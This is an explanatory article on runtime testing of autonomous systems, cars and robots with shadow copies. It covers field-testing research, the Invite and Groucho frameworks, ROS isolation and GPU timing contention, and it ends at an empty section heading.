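# Runtime testing of autonomous systems with shadow copies

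## What is runtime testing with a shadow copy?

Runtime testing means testing a system after it has been put into use, in the setting where people use it. In the form described here, a second instance of the system, called a shadow copy, runs beside the working one. The shadow copy receives the same real inputs or starts from the same real state, but it cannot act on the world. Engineers have used this method on web services, server programs, embedded controllers and cars.

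A car can run a new version of its driving software while the present version steers and brakes. The new version receives the same camera images and computes its own steering and braking commands several times a second, but these never reach the wheels. The car can store them so that engineers can later compare them with what the car did. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla quietly updates software to test new Autopilot features*, Tesla runs two such systems in parallel, one controlling the vehicle and the other using real-world data to test how new software would behave. In a letter quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla wrote that features in "shadow mode" run "in the background without actuating vehicle controls", and that it compares them with its existing Autopilot and with how people drive.

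The *live system* is the instance whose outputs take effect, and the *shadow copy* runs beside it but cannot act. In the car, the shadow copy is also a *candidate version*, a new version that engineers test before it replaces the one in use. The *system under test* is whatever testers are examining, which here is the candidate version, not the software that is driving. Testers also need an *oracle*, a means of deciding whether an observed behaviour is correct. The oracle can be a traffic rule, a human driver or an earlier version of the software.

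*Failure* and *fault* are also easy to confuse. *A Survey of Field-based Testing Techniques* (Bertolino, Braione and colleagues, 2021) uses *failure* for an execution that leads to a wrong result, and *fault* for the flaw in the code that may cause such a result under specific conditions. If a car brakes hard for an overhead sign, the braking is a failure, and the flaw in the software that causes it is the fault. That fault can go unnoticed for years if the car never meets a sign of that shape at that angle. Testing finds faults by provoking failures, and a shadow copy can fail without hurting anyone.

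### Why laboratory tests leave faults behind

In *Quality Assurance of Software Applications using the In Vivo Testing Approach*, Murphy, Kaiser and colleagues looked at why developers cannot find every fault before release and so need to keep testing afterwards. They went through the documented faults of three open-source Java programs and picked out those that tests in the field could have found. Users had caught most of the documented faults after release. Two of the programs, OSCache and Apache JCS, keep frequently used data in a cache; the third, Apache Tomcat, runs web applications.

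Some of the faults did not show up in tests that started from a clean state. Apache JCS miscounted its contents by two whenever the cache was full, but a test that creates a new cache, adds a few items and counts them never fills it. Other faults depended on settings. Tomcat has more than 60 configurable parameters, many of which accept any text or number, and Murphy and colleagues cite a count of over 19 trillion possible combinations for Internet Explorer. A few faults depended on environments that did not exist when the program was released. One OSCache function worked on the Solaris 8 operating system but failed on Solaris 9, which came out after that version of OSCache. Users also put programs into states that no tester had thought of. Some faults appeared only intermittently, as when Tomcat created a session while another thread was clearing out expired ones.

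Robots and cars pose additional difficulties. In *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems*, Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues (2024) point out that simulators do not reproduce physical phenomena realistically enough, that a robot changes its environment by acting in it, and that environments with people in them are hard to model.

Wang, Brun and Orso measured how large the gap is between tests and use for four Java systems in *Behavioral Execution Comparison* (2017). For JetUML, an editor for software diagrams, they recorded students in an online master's programme, most of them professional developers, as they drew diagrams for their course projects. Of the 147 people who sent in recordings, 83 supplied usable ones. The other three systems, Commons IO, Commons Lang and Log4j, are code libraries, which are used by other programs. For each library, the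 researchers took five open-source projects that depend on it and ran those projects' own tests as a stand-in for real use.

They then compared these field executions with the test suites that the systems' developers had written, using four descriptions of behaviour. Two were simple: which statements of the code ran, and which methods (named blocks of code) ran. For the next, the researchers planted small artificial errors in the libraries, known as mutants, and recorded which of them each set of executions exposed. The last description consisted of short sequences of method calls, up to three in a row, which the paper calls temporal invariants. For each description, let $F$ be the set of items that occurred in the field and $T$ the set that occurred in the tests. The share of field behaviour absent from the tests is

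$$D = \frac{|F \setminus T|}{|F|}.$$

| Behaviour compared | Average share absent from the tests | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements executed | 6.2% | 0.3% (Commons Lang) | 13.0% (JetUML) |
| Methods executed | 7.7% | 0.8% (Commons Lang) | 15.4% (JetUML) |
| Mutants exposed (libraries only) | 8.6% | 1.2% (Commons Lang) | 18.2% (Commons IO) |
| Sequences of method calls | 52.6% | 24.3% (Commons Lang) | 80.5% (JetUML) |

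The jump in the last row occurs even though these programs were well tested by the usual standard, with test suites that executed more than three quarters of the code. The tests reached nearly all the code that people used, but in other orders and from other states. Every JetUML test that copied something pasted it immediately, whereas real users sometimes copied, then cut, then pasted. Some users started the program and chose "Undo" before doing anything else, which crashed it. No test covered that case, and only the comparison of call sequences detected it. JetUML's developers confirmed the fault and fixed it.

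Adding more tests of the same kind helped little. Wang and colleagues supplemented the tests for three of the four systems with suites from EvoSuite, which generates tests automatically. For JetUML, the share of untested call sequences fell from 80.5% to 76.7%. For the two libraries, the generated tests exposed none of the mutants that the developers' tests had missed but field use had exposed.

The 52.6% measures untested behaviour, most of which is probably harmless because many operations work equally well in either order. The study links one real crash to untested behaviour and does not estimate how many others there might be. It also covers only four systems, and for three of them the "field" consisted of other people's tests. On average, 60.7% of the statements that the tests executed never ran in the field sample, so real use is no substitute for a test suite. Still, the study shows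 that ordinary use makes even well-tested software behave in ways its developers did not check. Software that has to cope with traffic is unlikely to do better than a diagram editor in this respect.

One response is never to stop testing. Leon Osterweil of the University of Massachusetts named the idea in his keynote "Perpetually Testing Software", listed for 22 May in the programme of a San Francisco conference (Software Research, *Quality Week '96*, 1996). Developers normally separate code from its specifications, test cases and analysis tools when they release it. In *Continuous Self-Evaluation for the Self-Improvement of Software*, Clarke and Osterweil (2000) proposed keeping deployed code "tethered" to these, so that testing could continue indefinitely, using the computing power and patterns of use found where the software runs. They thought such a tether might suit a research prototype,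 but found it unthinkable for mission-critical real-time software in a secure military setting to have direct contact with its development environment while in service.

Murphy and colleagues name perpetual testing as their main inspiration, though a few researchers had tested software in the field before the practice had that name. The earliest study of field testing that Bertolino and colleagues found dates from 1989, and substantial research began in 2002.

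### Where a test can run

Bertolino and colleagues wrote the standard survey of this research. They searched broadly and found 1,238 records, cut these down by hand, and then followed citations to add more, ending with 79 studies published between 1989 and 2017. They found no consistent vocabulary, so they proposed one. They define the *field* as the set of all environments in which an application can be fully operational. For a phone app, that means millions of differently configured phones. By the same logic, the field for driving software is every car that carries it, wherever the car goes.

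Their classification turns on where the test runs and which instance it runs on.

| Kind of testing | Where it runs | What the testers run | Term in Bertolino and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory testing | Developer's environment | A test instance, on cases the testers devised | In-house or in-vitro testing |
| Laboratory testing with field data | Developer's environment | A test instance, with information collected from real use | Ex-vivo testing |
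| Separate-instance testing | Environment of use | An instance other than the live system | Offline field testing |
| Live-instance testing | Environment of use | The live system itself | Online field testing |

Testing with a shadow copy is a form of separate-instance testing. If a carmaker records camera images on the road and later runs a candidate version of its software on them at headquarters, it is doing laboratory testing with field data. If the candidate runs in the car and processes the images as they arrive, the same comparison becomes separate-instance testing. This is more awkward, but the candidate then runs on the car's own computer, at the pace of real traffic, and on everything the cameras deliver rather than only the images someone chose to keep.

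Testing the live system directly is even more representative, since there is no copy that might differ from the original. It is also more dangerous, because a test can easily interfere with the system's work. A separate instance reduces that risk, but Bertolino and colleagues note that it can be expensive to obtain and may still interact with the outside world through a file or network connection unless the testers close those routes. The measures that keep a test from changing the live system's state, timing or outputs are called *isolation*.

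Most of the techniques in the survey test the live system rather than a separate instance. Of the 79 studies, 59 concern programs on remote servers, where a spare machine is easy to get, and 10 concern embedded software, which runs inside a car or other machine. The academic literature on field testing is therefore mostly about web services, and its conclusions need some care when applied to vehicles.

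The words "offline" and "online" are confusing here because driving researchers use them in a different sense. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, call a test offline when a driving network receives images prepared in advance and the tester measures how far its steering angles deviate from the expected ones. The network's answers don't affect the next image, an arrangement engineers call *open loop*. Ul Haq and colleagues call a test online when the network's steering moves the car and so determines what the camera shows next, which makes it *closed loop*. Most such tests take place in simulators because testing on real roads is expensive and often dangerous. A closed-loop run in a simulator is thus "online" for Ul Haq and colleagues but laboratory testing for Bertolino and colleagues. In the experiments of Ul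 Haq and colleagues, many safety violations that occurred in closed loop had not shown up as large errors in open loop.

Monitoring specialists use "online" and "offline" in yet another way. Caldas and colleagues define online monitoring as checking a robot's data as it is produced, and offline monitoring as checking the stored data afterwards. The terms "separate-instance testing", "open loop" and "closed loop" avoid this ambiguity.

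### What testers copy, what they feed it, and when the result counts

Within separate-instance testing, shadow copies vary a good deal, and most of the variation comes down to three decisions.

A shadow copy can be a duplicate of the live version, a candidate version, or a model that imitates the system but runs faster or uses fewer resources. Given the same inputs, a duplicate will mostly do what the live system does, apart from effects of timing and chance, so it becomes useful when testers do something with it that would be too risky on the original. Invite, the framework built by Murphy and colleagues, copies a running program and executes a test inside the copy. Hosek and Cadar, whose work Bertolino and colleagues summarise, replay a program's execution on a shadow instance so that engineers can analyse it there at their own pace. With a candidate version, a plain comparison is informative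 because any difference in output comes from the change or from timing and chance. A model can be fast, but every conclusion drawn from it depends on how well it matches the real system.

The simplest choice is to feed the copy the live system's own inputs, as in the car. Testers can also alter those inputs. In metamorphic testing, a family of techniques, they change a real input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. For instance, mirroring a camera image left to right should change the sign of the computed steering angle. Testers can check this relation without knowing the correct angle, so it serves as the test oracle. Testers can also feed the copy a forecast of the inputs the live system is about to receive. This is necessary for a *look-ahead run*, in which a copy or model starts from the current state and runs faster than real time to predict what is about to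 happen.

Systems differ in when they need the test result. Invite logs the outcome of each test, and a developer can read it at any later time. In other systems, a new version takes over only if it passes. Bertolino and colleagues describe a platform by Goh and colleagues that runs a replica on states and inputs taken from the operational system. Once the replica has passed, the operators replace the operational system with it. Tesla did something similar in January 2017. Electrek (2017) reported Elon Musk's announcement that new Autopilot software was downloading to all cars with the latest hardware "in non-actuating mode to assess reliability", and would start to actuate by the end of the week if the results looked good. The most demanding option is to require a result before the live system carries out a particular action. The survey gives an example from ordinary software, in which Gu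 and colleagues test a repair for a Java error in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, before they apply it to the running program.

This last decision determines how quickly the test must produce a verdict. Logging can be delayed, and a release can be postponed for a few days, but a collision warning has to arrive while the car can still brake. The decision also determines how much harm a wrong verdict can do. An error in a log wastes a few hours of an engineer's time, whereas an error in a check that can hold up an action may stop the live system from doing the right thing.

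### Monitoring, canary releases and backup controllers

Several established practices resemble shadow testing closely enough that people mix them up with it.

*Passive monitoring* only watches the live system. Its more rigorous form, runtime verification, checks the record of what the system did against a property written in a formal language. Caldas and colleagues give the example of a monitor that switches a robot into a recovery mode when it breaks a safety constraint. A monitor can detect that the live system came too close to a wall, but not what the next version would have done in the same corridor, or what the present version would do if someone now pressed "Undo". To find that out, some instance of the system has to compute the behaviour. Murphy and colleagues make the same distinction when they describe their method as active testing, which goes beyond monitoring. Bertolino and colleagues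 likewise left runtime verification out of their survey because they considered it only weakly related to field testing. In practice, a shadow copy still depends on some form of monitoring to capture the inputs it receives.

In a *canary release*, a company gives the new version to a small share of its users and extends it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. Because the new version acts, its mistakes reach real people, though few of them, but the company also learns how the world responds to its actions. A shadow copy can't provide that information because nothing responds to it. The two methods can easily be combined in a single release. When Tesla sent its January 2017 update to a large group of cars in non-actuating mode, a first group of 1,000 cars had already received the software, according to Electrek.

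A *backup controller* resembles a shadow copy because it also runs beside the system in charge, often on the same inputs, but it has the authority to take over. Lee and Sha used this principle in a scheme for upgrading real-time embedded software, built on an architecture called Simplex. The original component and its upgrade both run, the system compares their outputs, and if the upgrade misbehaves, the original takes control again. Bertolino and colleagues classify the scheme as separate-instance testing, but the upgraded component does real work, and the old component can step in to protect the system. A shadow copy offers no such protection because it can't take control. If the live version fails to brake, the car still hits the obstacle, even if the shadow copy computed and logged the right braking force.

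## How can a copy run without disturbing the live system?

A test can damage a live program by changing its state. For example, one test of a set, a collection that holds each item at most once, adds an object, removes it, and checks that the set no longer contains it. The check should succeed whatever the set held beforehand, so it is worth running on sets that real users have filled. But if the set is a full cache, adding the test object pushes out another item, and removing the object does not bring that item back.

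Invite, a Java framework by Murphy and colleagues, avoids such damage by running tests in a short-lived copy of the program. They use the add-and-remove test to explain how this works.

### Copying the whole process

The developers prepare the program before release. For the method `add`, they write a companion method `testAdd`, which takes the same argument and returns true or false. They list the methods they want to test, and when they recompile the program, a tool inserts a small check into each one. A configuration file gives each method a probability ρ, which an administrator can change later. Once the program is in use, a test proceeds as follows:

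1. The program calls `add` with some object.
2. The inserted check makes a random draw and, with probability ρ, asks for a test. If the permitted number of tests is already running, no new test starts.
3. Invite *forks* the process. The operating system creates a second process with the same memory contents, at the same point in the program.
4. In the second process, `testAdd` adds the object, removes it and looks for it. Meanwhile, the original process carries on with the real `add`.
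5. Invite logs whether the test passed and ends the second process.

After a fork, the two processes share the same memory, and the operating system copies a block of it only when one of them writes to that block. This technique, called *copy-on-write*, avoids the delay of duplicating all the memory first. Even if the set holds a million items, adding and removing one object changes only a few blocks. The test starts from the live program's state, and nothing it writes to memory reaches the live program.

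Murphy and colleagues measured Invite's overhead on OSCache, one of the caching programs whose faults they had studied. Their benchmark made 100,000 random calls that added, fetched and removed items or emptied the cache. Without Invite, it took 1,062 ms. They then ran it with Invite, allowing one test at a time on a machine with two processor cores and up to three on a machine with four. The tests ran on different cores from the program.

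| Chance of a test per call (ρ) | Overhead, one test at a time | Tests per second | Overhead, up to three at a time | Tests per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (checks only) | 1.6% | 0 | 1.6% | 0 |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 34.9 | 32.8% | 57.4 |
| 1% | 7.3% | 44.7 | 48.1% | 198.3 |
| 10% | 20.1% | 45.5 | 53.2% | 226.0 |
| 100% | 26.6% | 55.4 | 60.0% | 242.3 |

The 26.6% figure seems to be a mistake, because the running time it is based on, 1,299 ms, is only 22.3% above the baseline. The 60% figure is also rough, because Murphy and colleagues give the same baseline, to the millisecond, for both machines.

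Raising ρ from 0.1% to 100% increased the number of tests from 39 to 72, less than double, because only one could run at a time. The lowest setting therefore gives the most tests relative to its overhead. At about 35 tests a second, a single running program completes three million tests a day with an overhead of 5%.

That 5% is an average, so it doesn't show how long each fork pauses the program. An ordinary call in the benchmark took about 0.01 ms. At ρ = 0.1%, the 39 tests together added 35 ms to the time taken by the inserted checks. If forking accounts for all of that, each fork paused the program for about 0.9 ms, the length of about 85 ordinary calls. A person waiting for a web page wouldn't notice that pause, but for a controller that has to respond at fixed times, the longest pause matters more than the average, and Murphy and colleagues do not report it.

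To see whether Invite catches real faults, the researchers tested it on a version of OSCache with three known ones. A student who did not know the purpose of the work spent two hours writing ordinary tests for the affected methods, and all of them passed. The student then converted them into tests for Invite in less than an hour. All three faults appeared within two hours when OSCache ran with Invite and a driver program used the cache at random. The last fault to appear needed a full cache, which random use seldom produced. A similar fault in Apache JCS appeared in less than an hour. These runs used artificial input on the researchers' own machines, so they show that Invite catches such faults once the right state arises, but not how often real use would produce that state.

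Murphy and colleagues also describe a serious gap. A fork copies a program's memory, but not its files, databases or network traffic. One of the OSCache faults involved removing a cache entry stored on disk. If a forked test removes such an entry, it deletes a file that the live program is still using. A message the test sends to another computer arrives as if the live program had sent it. Developers can write a clean-up routine for Invite to run after each test. Murphy and colleagues also planned to combine Invite with DejaView, which gives a process its own view of the file system, but this would not have isolated external databases or the network.

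In *Toward In-Vivo Testing of Mobile Applications*, Ceccato, Gazzola and colleagues propose testing Android apps in a managed profile, a feature meant for employees who use their own phones for work. The phone installs a second copy of the app with its own user identity, memory and storage. A profile manager can revoke that copy's permission to use the internet or make calls. The copy starts without the user's data, whereas a fork inherits everything the live program holds in memory. They point out that complete isolation would defeat the purpose of testing on a user's phone, which is to exploit what is particular to that phone.

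### Suspending the program and rolling it back

Groucho, another framework for Java, runs tests without a second process. Bertolino, De Angelis and colleagues presented its current form in *In Vivo Test and Rollback of Java Applications As They Are* (2023). If Groucho starts a test when the program reaches a chosen method, it pauses the program's other threads, which are strands of work that run in parallel. It then runs the test on the live objects and afterwards restores them to their earlier state. It saves an object only when the test first uses it, so testing one list does not require copying the whole program. Strictly speaking, this is live-instance testing, because there is no shadow copy.

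Groucho modifies the compiled program as Java loads it, so testers do not need the source code. It can also save and restore states in layers, which lets several tests in a row start from the same state. Nobody has measured Groucho against Invite, because Groucho's developers could not obtain a working version of Invite. They object that each Invite fork reserves as much memory as a second running instance of the program, although copy-on-write should keep actual use well below that.

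The developers measured Groucho's own overhead, excluding any overhead from users' tests. Their benchmark program ran between 5 and 100 threads that mixed calculation with waiting. When 1% of calls started a test, the running time grew in proportion to the number of threads, because every test stopped all the other threads. With 30 threads, the running time also grew in proportion to the chance that a call started a test. When only one call in 10,000 started a test, the average running time was 15.97 seconds with Groucho and 15.95 seconds without it. The developers call this overhead negligible or small. At individual thread counts, however, the program ran anywhere from 10% faster to 17.5% slower with Groucho, so the benchmark was noisy enough to hide an overhead of a few percent.

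Such a low rate of testing is still useful if the program has many users. If $N$ people run the program, each of them calls the method $E$ times a day, and each call starts a test with probability $p$, the expected number of tests per day is

$$N \times p \times E.$$

With 100,000 users, 10,000 calls each and $p = 10^{-4}$, that makes 100,000 tests a day, although each user's program runs only one.

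Groucho also found two of the faults that Invite had caught, one in OSCache and one in Apache JCS. Field use was simulated, as it was for Invite. The developers filled each cache to a random level in 150 sessions and ran a set of tests that had found nothing in the laboratory. The JCS fault appeared in 42 sessions and the OSCache fault in 49, always when the cache was full or nearly full.

Pausing the other threads slows a web server's reply, but in a moving car, one of those threads may be the one that brakes. Rollback restores memory but, like forking, leaves files, databases and networks to the developer. No software can undo physical movement, so if a test sends a command to the brakes, rolling back the program does not return the car to where it was.

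### Keeping the copy's commands from the motors

A shadow copy on a robot must receive sensor data but send no commands. Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages over named channels, called topics. A camera node, for example, publishes its images on a topic, and any number of other nodes can subscribe to it. A shadow copy can therefore get its sensor data simply by subscribing to the same topics as the live system.

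An unmodified shadow copy publishes its steering commands on the same topic as the live system, and the motor's node acts on both. Caldas and colleagues recommend isolating components with an intermediary that can inspect, change or block the messages between them. One way to isolate the copy is to rename topics at start-up. If the copy publishes on "steering_shadow" and the motor's node subscribes to "steering", the copy's commands go only to the log. An intermediary can cause delays and errors, so it is safer in the shadow copy's path than in the live system's.

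Renaming topics doesn't fully isolate a shadow copy from the live system. ROS nodes can also send each other direct requests and change shared settings, and an intermediary on the topics intercepts neither. For example, if a shadow copy tells the map server to start a new map, it deletes the map the live system is using. Similarly, if it requests a longer exposure from a shared camera, the live system receives the altered images. The shadow copy therefore has to use the live system's exposure setting, even if its developers designed it for a different one.

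In ROS 2, the successor to the original framework, nodes find one another automatically. According to the ROS documentation, this causes cross-talk between tests that run in parallel, and giving each test its own domain ID, a number that separates one group of nodes from another, prevents it. A separate domain ID cuts a shadow copy off from the camera as well as the motors, so engineers have to add a one-way relay that passes sensor messages to the copy.

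The advice on isolation comes from a set of 20 guidelines for checking ROS robots in the field, eight for developers and twelve for quality-assurance teams. Caldas and colleagues drafted the first eight guidelines from existing surveys and a literature search, which they narrowed from 262 papers to 27. Comments from three robotics experts included requests for concrete examples. The list grew to 20 as the researchers made further searches and downloaded 1,088 open-source ROS repositories to look for code that already did what they were recommending.

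In a survey, people who build and test robots judged whether each guideline was useful, clear and applicable to systems they had worked on. The survey received 55 answers after 1,032 emails and several public posts. Most respondents agreed on most points. For three guidelines, the answers did not establish that people could apply them: identifying security and privacy constraints, automating the creation of tests, and building models for use during operation. Some respondents explained that their projects were too small to justify the work. The survey indicates that experienced people find the advice sensible, but it does not show that robots tested this way have fewer faults. People who answer a voluntary questionnaire about field testing are also likely to favour it already.

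Evidence on the overhead of isolation is thin. Caldas and colleagues note that researchers rarely report it. They cite one framework for distributed systems whose developers found the total overhead tolerable but gave no detailed breakdown for the isolation techniques. The project's website, *Guidelines for Developers and QA Teams*, lists new examples from March 2026 for other guidelines but none for isolation.

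### Time on a shared processor

A shadow copy can cause an accident by delaying the live system, even if its commands are never carried out. Caldas and colleagues advise testers to decide in advance how much overhead a robot can tolerate. They compare the robot's normal performance with the performance it needs. The difference is available for testing, so if the two are close, there is no capacity left for a test.

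Suppose a live task receives a camera frame every 100 ms and needs 60 ms to process it, leaving 40 ms free in each cycle. A copy on the same processor also needs 60 ms per frame. Over three cycles it gets 120 ms, which is enough for only two of the three frames. It starts on the first frame at 60 ms, when the live task has finished, pauses at 100 ms when the next frame arrives, and finishes at 180 ms. It finishes the second frame at 300 ms and has to skip the third.

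In general, let $T$ be the length of the cycle, $C$ the time the live task needs and $S$ the time the shadow copy needs for one frame. The share of frames the copy can handle is

$$f = \min\left(1, \frac{T - C}{S}\right).$$

This share tends to be smallest in the situations most worth testing. If a crowded junction raises the processing time to 80 ms, a copy with the same workload also needs 80 ms but gets only 20, so it handles one frame in four. Missing frames can also change how the copy behaves. Software that estimates a cyclist's speed from successive images may do badly when every third image is missing, and a tester could mistake this for a fault in the candidate version. Engineers can shrink the copy, lower its frame rate for the whole run, or store frames and process them when the car is parked, though the last option no longer tests whether the new version keeps pace with traffic.

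The calculation also assumes that the live task always goes first and that the two programs compete only for processor time. On real hardware they also share memory, power and usually a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs neural networks. Several recent experiments have measured what happens when neural networks share a GPU. They used ordinary networks or driving tasks rather than a complete shadow driving system, but the programs compete for hardware in the same way.

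Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) come closest to a shadow test in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*. They wanted to know whether several networks that vote on an answer could share one chip. They first found the highest rate at which each of six image-recognition networks could run alone without missing a deadline. They then held each network at that rate while gradually increasing the rate of a second copy running beside it.

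On the Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and similar devices, the two copies together drew close to 20 watts, the most the board allows. The GPU's clock speed repeatedly dropped to about half, and the first network began to miss deadlines. Martín and colleagues also tried Green Contexts, a feature that reserves separate parts of the GPU for each program, but it could not help when the whole GPU slowed down. They repeated the test on the larger Jetson Orin AGX, which can draw 50 watts, giving each network the same amount of GPU as before. The first network then met almost all its deadlines, even when they drove the second faster than it could sustain. The power limit had caused the missed deadlines, which an engineer could not have learned from processor use alone.

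Reserving part of a GPU for a shadow copy lowers the live system's maximum speed, even when the copy is idle. On the Orin Nano, confining a network to half of the GPU cut its maximum rate by 38% to 45%. The largest network fell from 33 images a second to 18. Some data-centre GPUs can divide their memory as well as their computing units, which gave the best isolation in these experiments, but the Jetson boards lack this feature.

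The number of programs running at once also matters. Chakraborty, Tavernier and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson*, ran one, two, four and eight copies of image-processing networks on an Orin Nano. With one or two copies of a network called ResNet50, each batch took 1 to 2 ms. With four, the time grew about thirtyfold, and with eight, about seventyfold. The copies were waiting for the CPU cores that hand work to the GPU, while the GPU's computing units were often idle. They found that times stayed stable when the number of processes was at most half the number of CPU cores. A robot running three such processes on a six-core board is already at that limit, and adding a shadow copy of all three would put it at twice the limit.

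Running out of memory can cause a more abrupt failure. On these boards the GPU and the main processor share memory, and each copy of a network needs its own portion. Four copies of one network on the older Jetson Nano used up the memory and made the whole device restart. On a moving robot, a shadow copy that did this would also shut down the live system. Engineers therefore need to cap the copy's memory as well as its processing time.

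Giving the live system priority over its copy makes disturbance less likely but doesn't rule it out. *UrgenGo* (2025) describes a scheduler that sends work to the GPU in order of urgency, tested on tasks from automated driving. When no task had a tight deadline, every scheduling method in the comparison missed fewer than 1.5% of deadlines. As the proportion of tight deadlines rose, every method, including UrgenGo, missed more, although UrgenGo's advantage grew.

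Timing measurements made with one version may not hold for the next. *PairSight* (2026) reports that how much two programs sharing a GPU slow each other down depends on which of their operations run at the same time. How heavily each program uses the GPU does not predict the slowdown, and one program may slow down more than the other. So a candidate version with a redesigned network can disturb the live system even if the previous version did not. If the candidate and the live system share a GPU, engineers have to repeat the timing tests for every candidate before it goes into a car.

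No method yet fully guarantees that a copy won't disturb the live system. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) surveys work on timing in driving software and concludes that each advance strengthens one layer, but no combination fully guarantees the safety of the whole system. It lists tools that detect missed deadlines during operation, such as TILDE, which also tracks the age of the data in each message. Engineers could use such a monitor to shut down the shadow copy when the live system's data starts to arrive late. Running the copy on a separate computer is safer still, because the two systems then share only sensors, wiring and electricity.

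### Electricity, data and privacy

A second computer also uses energy. Suppose a delivery robot has a 500 watt-hour battery and normally draws 100 watts, so it runs for five hours. A shadow computer that draws another 20 watts shortens this to four hours and ten minutes. Ceccato and colleagues suggest running tests on a phone only while its owner is not using it. That suits a test that needs only the phone's settings and installed apps, but a shadow driving system needs traffic, so it has to run while the live system is busiest.

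The amount of data is also large. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists the sensors on an automated vehicle: seven cameras of 1920 by 1200 pixels, running at 42 to 120 frames a second, and a laser scanner that measures 115,200 points ten times a second. At three bytes per pixel, the cameras alone produce at least

$$7 \times 42 \times 1920 \times 1200 \times 3 \approx 2.0 \times 10^{9} \text{ bytes per second}.$$

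Duplicating every image for the shadow copy moves another two gigabytes a second through memory that the live system is also using. Both systems can instead read images from the same place in memory, provided the shadow copy has no permission to write there. An hour of driving produces more than seven terabytes of data, which is too much to send to the developer, so the vehicle has to compare the two systems itself and send only results and selected recordings.

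Those recordings raise privacy concerns. A shadow copy that discards each image after processing it keeps no more personal information than the live system does. But a copy that saves recordings of the moments when the two disagreed will collect faces, number plates and places the owner has visited. Murphy and colleagues described a similar problem in other software. They considered sending the developer a snapshot of a program's memory and files whenever a test failed, so that the developer could reproduce the fault, but acknowledged that this could raise privacy and security issues. Snapshots that better explain a failure are also likely to contain more information about the user.

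Encryption protects data in transit but slightly increases the processor load. Caldas and colleagues cite a study in which secure channels between ROS nodes raised the average load by 2% to 5%. The added load leaves less time for testing. Some of their survey respondents saw little need for such measures because academic robots seldom handle sensitive information. Others preferred to keep the robot off the internet, which protects the recordings but means that someone has to collect the test results from the robot by hand.

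## How is a new version tested beside the one in use?

Autonomic software monitors itself while it runs and adds, removes or replaces components to repair a failure or handle a heavier load. Each change creates an untested version, and users can't wait for a laboratory to test it. King, Babich and colleagues (2007), in *Towards self-testing in autonomic computing systems*, and King, Ramirez and colleagues (2007) set out to make such software test its own changes during operation.

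Suppose a program is about to double the size of its data container because the container is nearly full. In the *replica scheme*, the program copies the container, enlarges the copy and runs a set of tests on it. If the tests pass, the program enlarges the live container as well; otherwise it discards the copy, and users notice nothing. Stevens, Parsons and King tried this kind of testing on a small system with a self-managing data container.

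The *in-place scheme* uses no copy. The program first brings the live container into a safe state, where it has finished its current work and accepts no more. It then makes the change, runs the tests, and either resumes work or restores the old version. King, Allen and colleagues (2011), in *Safe Runtime Validation of Behavioral Adaptations in Autonomic Software*, made testing a step in the safe adaptation of a communication program. They objected that earlier methods tested only the part that had changed and missed faults elsewhere in the system. Their tests follow the dependencies between components to cover both the connections between them and the system as a whole.

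A replica needs memory, processing time and isolation. Its result can also go out of date, because the live container keeps filling while the tests run on the copy. Testing in place avoids both problems but interrupts the service. Bertolino and colleagues describe a technique by Lahami and colleagues that holds back a component's incoming requests until its tests are over. If requests arrive at a rate $\lambda$, the component can handle them at a higher rate $\mu$, and the tests take a time $\tau$, then $\lambda\tau$ requests are waiting when the tests end. The component needs a further

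$$\frac{\lambda\tau}{\mu - \lambda}$$

to clear them. With 50 requests a second, a capacity of 60 and tests that take four seconds, 200 requests pile up and the backlog lasts another 20 seconds.

Sometimes a replica is impossible. A company can't copy its bank's payment service, for example, and a robot with one arm has no second arm to test with. Testing in place works only if the system can stay in a safe state during the test. A web server can keep its users waiting for four seconds, but a car at 100 km/h travels 111 metres in that time, so engineers can test its steering software this way only when the car is parked. For a moving machine, they usually have to copy the software and either give the copy a simulated body or run it without a body.

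The evidence for both schemes comes from small prototypes. In his dissertation, *A self-testing approach for autonomic software*, King (2009) built self-testing into three applications and found that reusing their existing self-management code limited the extra development work and running time. The results suggest the approach is feasible, but don't show how many harmful changes it would stop in a large system.

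### Tests that change with the software

A program that changes itself can make its tests obsolete. If it removes a component, the tests for that component no longer apply, and if it adds one, the new component may have no tests. The thesis *Towards Change Propagating Test Models In Autonomic and Adaptive Systems* presents a method that updates the tests whenever the program's structure changes. Measured against a developer's manual updates, the method was highly accurate for removed components. The thesis describes the results for added components only as promising.

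Changing conditions can also make a test wrong. *An Empirical Analysis of the Mutation Operator for Run-Time Adaptive Testing* (Fredericks, 2018) studies a simulated network of servers that keep copies of the same data. One test checks how long a message takes to reach all the servers. If several links fail and the network switches to a slower but more robust layout, the test may fail even though the network is behaving correctly.

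Fredericks used Veritas, a method that adjusts such tests during operation. It identifies the current conditions, runs the tests they affect, and makes small random changes to the limits of those that fail. It then scores the old and new limits and keeps the better ones. It never changes tests of safety-critical behaviour, which made up 7 of the 36 tests in the server network and 17 of the 72 in a simulated robot vacuum cleaner.

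Adjusting the tests significantly raised their average score in both systems, while the size of the random changes made no significant difference. The score, however, rewards a test for agreeing with what the system does. Part of it depends on how far a measured value $v$ lies outside the permitted range, whose nearest limit is $b$:

$$1 - \frac{|v - b|}{|b|}.$$

If the limit is 6.0 seconds and a message takes 6.2, this part of the score is 0.97. With a limit of 6.2 seconds it would be 1, although the network is no faster. A higher score therefore doesn't show that the tests catch more faults, and Fredericks acknowledges that the tests may drift from their original purpose.

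Other researchers have made different parts of testing adaptive. *Self-Adaptive Testing in the Field* (Silva, Pelliccione and Bertolino, 2024) identifies 19 such studies published between 2012 and 2022. Some methods start a test when a phone app meets an untested configuration, others when a web service changes or someone asks for a new reliability estimate. The paper argues that adaptive tests are useful for any system that changes after release, including when developers update it or users change its settings.

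If the time limit is adjustable, the method may relax it until it passes a candidate version that is slower than its predecessor. A shadow run reduces this risk because the live version faces the same conditions at the same moment. The candidate isn't at fault if a failed link slows both versions equally, but a slowdown in the candidate alone is a regression, meaning the new version does something worse than the old one.

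### From the laboratory to limited use

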